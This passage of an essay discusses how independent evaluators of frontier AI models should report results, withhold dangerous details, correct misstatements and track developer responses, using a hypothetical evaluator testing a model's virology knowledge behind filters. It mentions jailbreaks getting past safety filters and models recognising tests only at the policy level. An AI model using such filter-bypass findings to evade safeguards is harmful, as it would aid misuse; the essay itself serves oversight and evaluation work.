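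A badly written duty could also reward false alarms. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would respond by listing every conceivable problem. The bill forbids material misrepresentations, but an exaggerated worry isn't necessarily a misrepresentation. People can also disagree honestly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise.

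A false alarm could be expensive, because a provisional order under the bill can last 45 days and would cost a developer up to $450 million if its model earns $10 million a day. If a mistaken report has a 1% chance of leading to that loss, its expected cost rises from $500,000 to $5 million. In the earlier example with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, this would raise the confidence needed to report from 9% to 50%. The government can keep the expected cost down by running its own test before it restricts anything, unless an attack seems close. The bill would also give the developer a fast hearing at which the government must justify the order.

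Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors if they follow established good practice. The same condition would work for reports to the authorities. An evaluator that got a second opinion, included the developer's reply and stated its confidence should be safe from lawsuits even if its report was wrong. The authority could also keep a record of how each evaluator's reports turned out. Officials would soon give lower priority to reports from an evaluator that claimed 70% confidence but was right one time in ten.

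## What to publish and what to withhold

An official who gets a confidential report about a dangerous model can phone the evaluator with questions. Everyone else has to rely on what the evaluator publishes and what the developer says about it. Developers have an advantage here because they largely control what information comes out and how people interpret it, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out.

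Two rules seem workable for public reports: evaluators should state how thoroughly they tested, and they should withhold a detail only if publishing it would do more harm than good. If a client misstates the findings, the evaluator must correct the record.

### What readers need to weigh a result

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It covers the threat being tested, how the testers built and scored the test, how they got the model to do its best, the results, human scores for comparison, and the conclusions. The group included people from METR and SecureBio and consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies.

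Under one demanding item, evaluators report which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. An evaluator who picks the threshold afterwards can make almost any score look reassuring. In the paper's example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it has them.

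STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the evaluator describes it properly. A developer therefore shouldn't cite a high STREAM score as evidence that its model is safe.

This year the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried and dropped, and tune their prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports only one can make a model look much stronger or weaker than it is. But the guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, which make up much of an outside evaluator's work.

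The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) also recommends that evaluators explain the purpose of the test and disclose conflicts of interest. The table below combines these three sources with the contract terms that affect a report.

| Item | What to state | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
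| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Exact version, system prompt, settings and host | That this is the version they use |
| Safeguards | Whether filters and safety training were active | That a model that refuses to answer doesn't know the answer |
| Access and time | What the evaluator could see and change, the hours it spent, and which requests the developer refused | That it could look wherever it liked |
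| Method | Number and type of questions, scoring, human comparison, and the tools the model had | That a low score means a weak model |
| Failed attempts | Prompts and settings that the testers dropped, and runs they abandoned | That they tried only one approach |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, number of runs, and signs that the model recognized the test | That small differences in score are meaningful |
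| Omissions | What kind of material is missing, who removed it and why, and whether the conclusion depends on it | That nothing important is missing |
| Terms | Client, payment, conflicts and the developer's rights over the text | That nobody else had a say |

The Canadian post shows why uncertainty belongs on this list. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 may be no better.

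Even experienced evaluators leave things out. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 didn't make clear which version METR had tested. When a reader asked, Sato replied that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this.

Developers' own reports have had bigger gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but none gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the model to perform, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

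The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. There is no reason to suspect deception, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one.

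### "No dangerous capability found"

Suppose Redfern, the evaluator in the specimen authorization, had tested an earlier Larkspur model and published this summary:

> Redfern tested Larkspur 2's knowledge of dangerous virology and found no dangerous capability.

A fuller account of the same work might read:

> From 5 to 9 October 2026, two Redfern testers spent 60 hours on Larkspur 2, build 2.4.0. They could send prompts and read the answers. Larkspur kept its filters on and declined to provide a version without them. The model refused 88 of 120 questions and answered 20 of the other 32 correctly. It scored 17% with refusals counted as wrong, while practising virologists averaged 40%. The testers reworded the refused questions in four ways, without success. They did not fine-tune the model or give it tools. Redfern has withheld the questions because they concern dangerous viruses. A government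 institute has read them and considers them suitable.

The short version depends on 17% being well below 40%. But of the 32 questions the model answered, it got 63% right (95% confidence interval 45% to 77%), which is better than the virologists did. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, so 63% could overstate its knowledge. Redfern learned that the filters blocked most of its questions, but it learned very little about what the model knows, and anyone who gets past the filters could use that knowledge. A fair one-sentence summary would be "Larkspur 2's filters blocked most dangerous virology questions over five days, but Redfern could not test what the model knows without them."

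In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues recommend that companies test models both with and without safeguards, and say most report results for only one. The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says developers' tests don't bring out their models' full capabilities, and that developers share too little for outsiders to tell how serious the problem is.

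The evaluator should write its own summary. METR (2025) acknowledges that summaries are always somewhat inaccurate but publishes them anyway, because otherwise people with less context will write their own. In Larkspur's case, its marketing department would probably write the summary instead.

### Details that could do harm

The Canadian post favours openness by default, with three exceptions. Evaluators should withhold test questions that would teach someone to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and some ordinary test questions. If a developer trained on the ordinary questions, even by accident, its model would score well without having the ability being tested. The post warns that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

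Readers can learn something about a test even when its questions are secret. McCaslin and colleagues include a sample weapons question with the pathogen and the modification hidden. Readers can still see that the model had to write a detailed laboratory protocol, and the researchers note that the question was of about average difficulty.

The Canadian post also distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Applied to four kinds of finding, this might look as follows:

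| Finding | Public | Trusted evaluators and governments | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An aggregate score | The score, its uncertainty and the method | Results for each question | Results for each question, without the hidden questions |
| A working jailbreak | That it exists, how often it works and what kind of content it unlocks | The prompts, if they need them to test other models | The prompts and transcripts, immediately |
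| A weapons-related test set | The topics, the number of questions, how experts checked them and a redacted sample | The full set, for vetted people with a specific need | The score and enough of the worst answers to fix the problem |
| Evidence that a safety claim is false | The claim, the conclusion and all the evidence that is safe to publish | All the evidence | All the evidence, with a short time to reply |

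Aggregate scores are usually harmless, but a would-be attacker could use a ranking of models by virology skill to choose one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of test results to show how capabilities are changing. Evaluators can use pooled results to warn people about a trend without publishing such a ranking, though pooling makes it harder to hold a particular developer responsible.

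Developers will most want to keep evidence against their safety claims private, but embarrassment to the developer isn't a reason for an evaluator to withhold anything. Suppose Larkspur advertises that its filters stop 99.9% of weapons requests, and Redfern gets 12 of 200 past them. If the claim covers requests like Redfern's, Redfern should have expected about 0.2 successes. Redfern should first check that the claim does cover them, because Larkspur may have measured ordinary users rather than determined attackers. If it does, Redfern can publish the advertised rate alongside its own result and withhold the prompts until Larkspur has had time to fix the filters.

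### Starting open or starting private

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency". Apollo Research, by contrast, gives every new project its highest privacy level by default, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it.

An evaluator that publishes by default and one that withholds by default would both keep a working jailbreak secret. They differ in what happens when nobody has made a decision. Suppose 5 in 100 projects contain something dangerous, and reviewers miss one in ten of those. An evaluator that publishes by default would then release something dangerous about once every 200 projects. If a busy evaluator that withholds by default does not review 30 of every 100 projects, it would leave about 28 harmless ones unpublished. Which error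 is worse depends on how dangerous the worst finding could be. In biology, one dangerous release could easily do more harm than leaving hundreds of harmless projects unpublished.

Apollo's default makes sense at the start of a project, when nobody knows what the evaluation will find and the evaluator can't take back anything it publishes. By the end, the evaluator knows what it found, so anyone who wants to withhold something should have to give a written reason and a date for reviewing the decision.

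The reason for withholding information matters because only some information becomes safe to publish over time. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. Much of that information becomes harmless once the developer releases the model, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain harmful. An evaluator that labels both "confidential" may needlessly withhold information about the model for years or release the pathogen instructions by mistake.

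### Sharing what is unsafe to publish

An evaluator that can't publish some of its evidence can at least let somebody else check it. Under STREAM, a report loses no marks for leaving out sensitive details if it confirms that an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and includes a statement from that body. The statement should specify what the reviewers read, whether there was good reason to withhold it, and whether it supports the published conclusion, because readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that the reviewers "reviewed the methodology".

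Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes one possible role for third parties as "laundering private evidence into sharable conclusions". "Laundering" is apt because readers can't see the evidence behind the conclusions. A second independent reviewer only partly solves this problem.

Governments also need clear limits on what they may do with the material. An institute that wants a jailbreak to test safeguards may work in the same building as an agency that wants to use it, or report to the same minister. The evaluator should encrypt such material, send it only to named people, state what they may use it for, and forbid them to pass it on without the evaluator's permission. It also needs a contract with the developer that allows the transfer.

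Evaluators can sometimes avoid sending the questions. If another evaluator wants to know how a model does on Redfern's secret virology test, Redfern can run the test and return only the score. But whoever hosts the model could record the questions, so Redfern needs the host to promise not to retain them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI offered evaluators such an arrangement on request, where technically feasible.

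METR wrote a private report for each of the four developers in its pilot, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could go into the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each developer could therefore get details about its own weaknesses that its rivals never saw.

### When a client misstates the findings

Suppose Larkspur's launch announcement says that Redfern "confirmed Larkspur 2 is safe". Redfern should send Larkspur corrected wording the same day, and publish a correction if the announcement hasn't changed within two working days. It shouldn't wait much longer, because most people who read a launch announcement do so in the first week.

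The duty should apply only when an evaluator learns of a misstatement that would change how a reasonable reader sees the result, since it can't follow everything a client's staff say. Leaving out the main caveat can change a reader's view as easily as a false number can. Correcting journalists or enthusiasts is worthwhile but shouldn't be compulsory, since the evaluator didn't agree to let them use its name.

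A correction can't force a developer to back down, but customers and regulators checking the developer's claim could find it on the evaluator's website. In 2017 David Norgrove, who chaired Britain's statistics watchdog, wrote a public letter telling Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, that he had misused official figures about British payments to the EU. Johnson rejected the complaint, but anyone who looked into the figures afterwards could find the letter.

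Because the client's statement is already public, an evaluator bound by confidentiality can still quote it and say that it is wrong. It can usually also state what it didn't test or conclude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described the poor terms and access of its 2023 work without needing to reveal its findings.

American auditing standards cover cases where an auditor learns that its published opinion may be wrong and the client won't help check it or tell investors. The auditor may then have to warn regulators and people it knows are relying on the opinion, but it needn't give the details. An evaluator under a strict NDA could similarly write: "Larkspur's description of our work is inaccurate and nobody should rely on it. Our contract prevents us from explaining why." Readers may imagine something worse than the truth, which gives Larkspur a good reason to allow a fuller explanation.

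A developer's right to approve publications, like the one OpenAI had over METR's GPT-5 report, could block even a short description of the work. If the right covered corrections, a developer that misstated something about the evaluation could stop the evaluator from correcting the misstatement. The contract should exempt corrections from approval. It should also include a short description of the work and let either side publish that description at any time.

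*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions. This right is a useful model. A similar clause could let an evaluator say whether the evidence supports a client's claim without revealing the evidence.

### Whether developers act on findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happens after outsiders publish a finding. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those,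 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case led to binding action.

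The 86% may overstate how many findings developers ignored. A developer that quietly fixes a jailbreak, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to the method, looks the same in this data as one that does nothing. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share without a fix would be 43%. Developers had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. And the researchers had to judge which responses were proportionate, so another team might have counted somewhat differently.

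The sample could be biased in either direction. If an evaluator reports a problem privately and the developer fixes it before release, the finding may never appear in a public report, which makes developers look worse than they are. But the sample also omits findings that developers stopped from being published, which makes them look better. Casper isn't neutral, since he also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues on giving evaluators deeper access. Other researchers can, however, check his count against public records.

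The study's firmest result is that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has fixed a serious problem. The researchers want formal rules for responses and follow-up like those in food, drugs and finance. Before such rules exist, evaluators could end each report with a list of findings, the developer's reply to each, and a date for a retest. METR did something similar in October 2025, when it published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of the open gpt-oss models along with OpenAI's follow-up.

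### Whether publishing makes developers share less

If developers rarely respond publicly, the value of publishing depends partly on what other people do with the evidence. Cotra argues that outside scientists would balance safety and speed differently from developers' staff, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less from going faster. She also thinks METR came fairly close to full openness in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR explained its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code, and she says a careful reader's interpretation is about as good as hers.

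The opposing view is that developers will show evaluators less if everything evaluators see is likely to become public. Anthropic presents the deep access it gives evaluators as an alternative to publishing information that could help malicious actors or has commercial value.

Publishing safety results can also expose developers to criticism they would avoid by withholding them. Reed and colleagues could grade only developers that had published enough to grade. China Economic Review reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It found a published safety result for only 31, and just nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders cannot criticise the methods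 of tests they don't know about. Reviewers could reduce the advantage of withholding results by scoring a missing report as zero instead of leaving it out of the comparison.

The objection is strong for internal documents and unreleased models, but much weaker for models on public sale, which an evaluator can usually test without special access. An evaluator should therefore publish almost everything about released models except what is dangerous. For non-public work, it can negotiate over which evidence to publish, but it should always publish its conclusion, an outline of its methods and the terms it worked under. Some developers will respond by sharing less, but readers can take that into account if the report lists what the developer refused to show. An evaluator that gives up its right to publish may see everything and still be unable to warn anyone.
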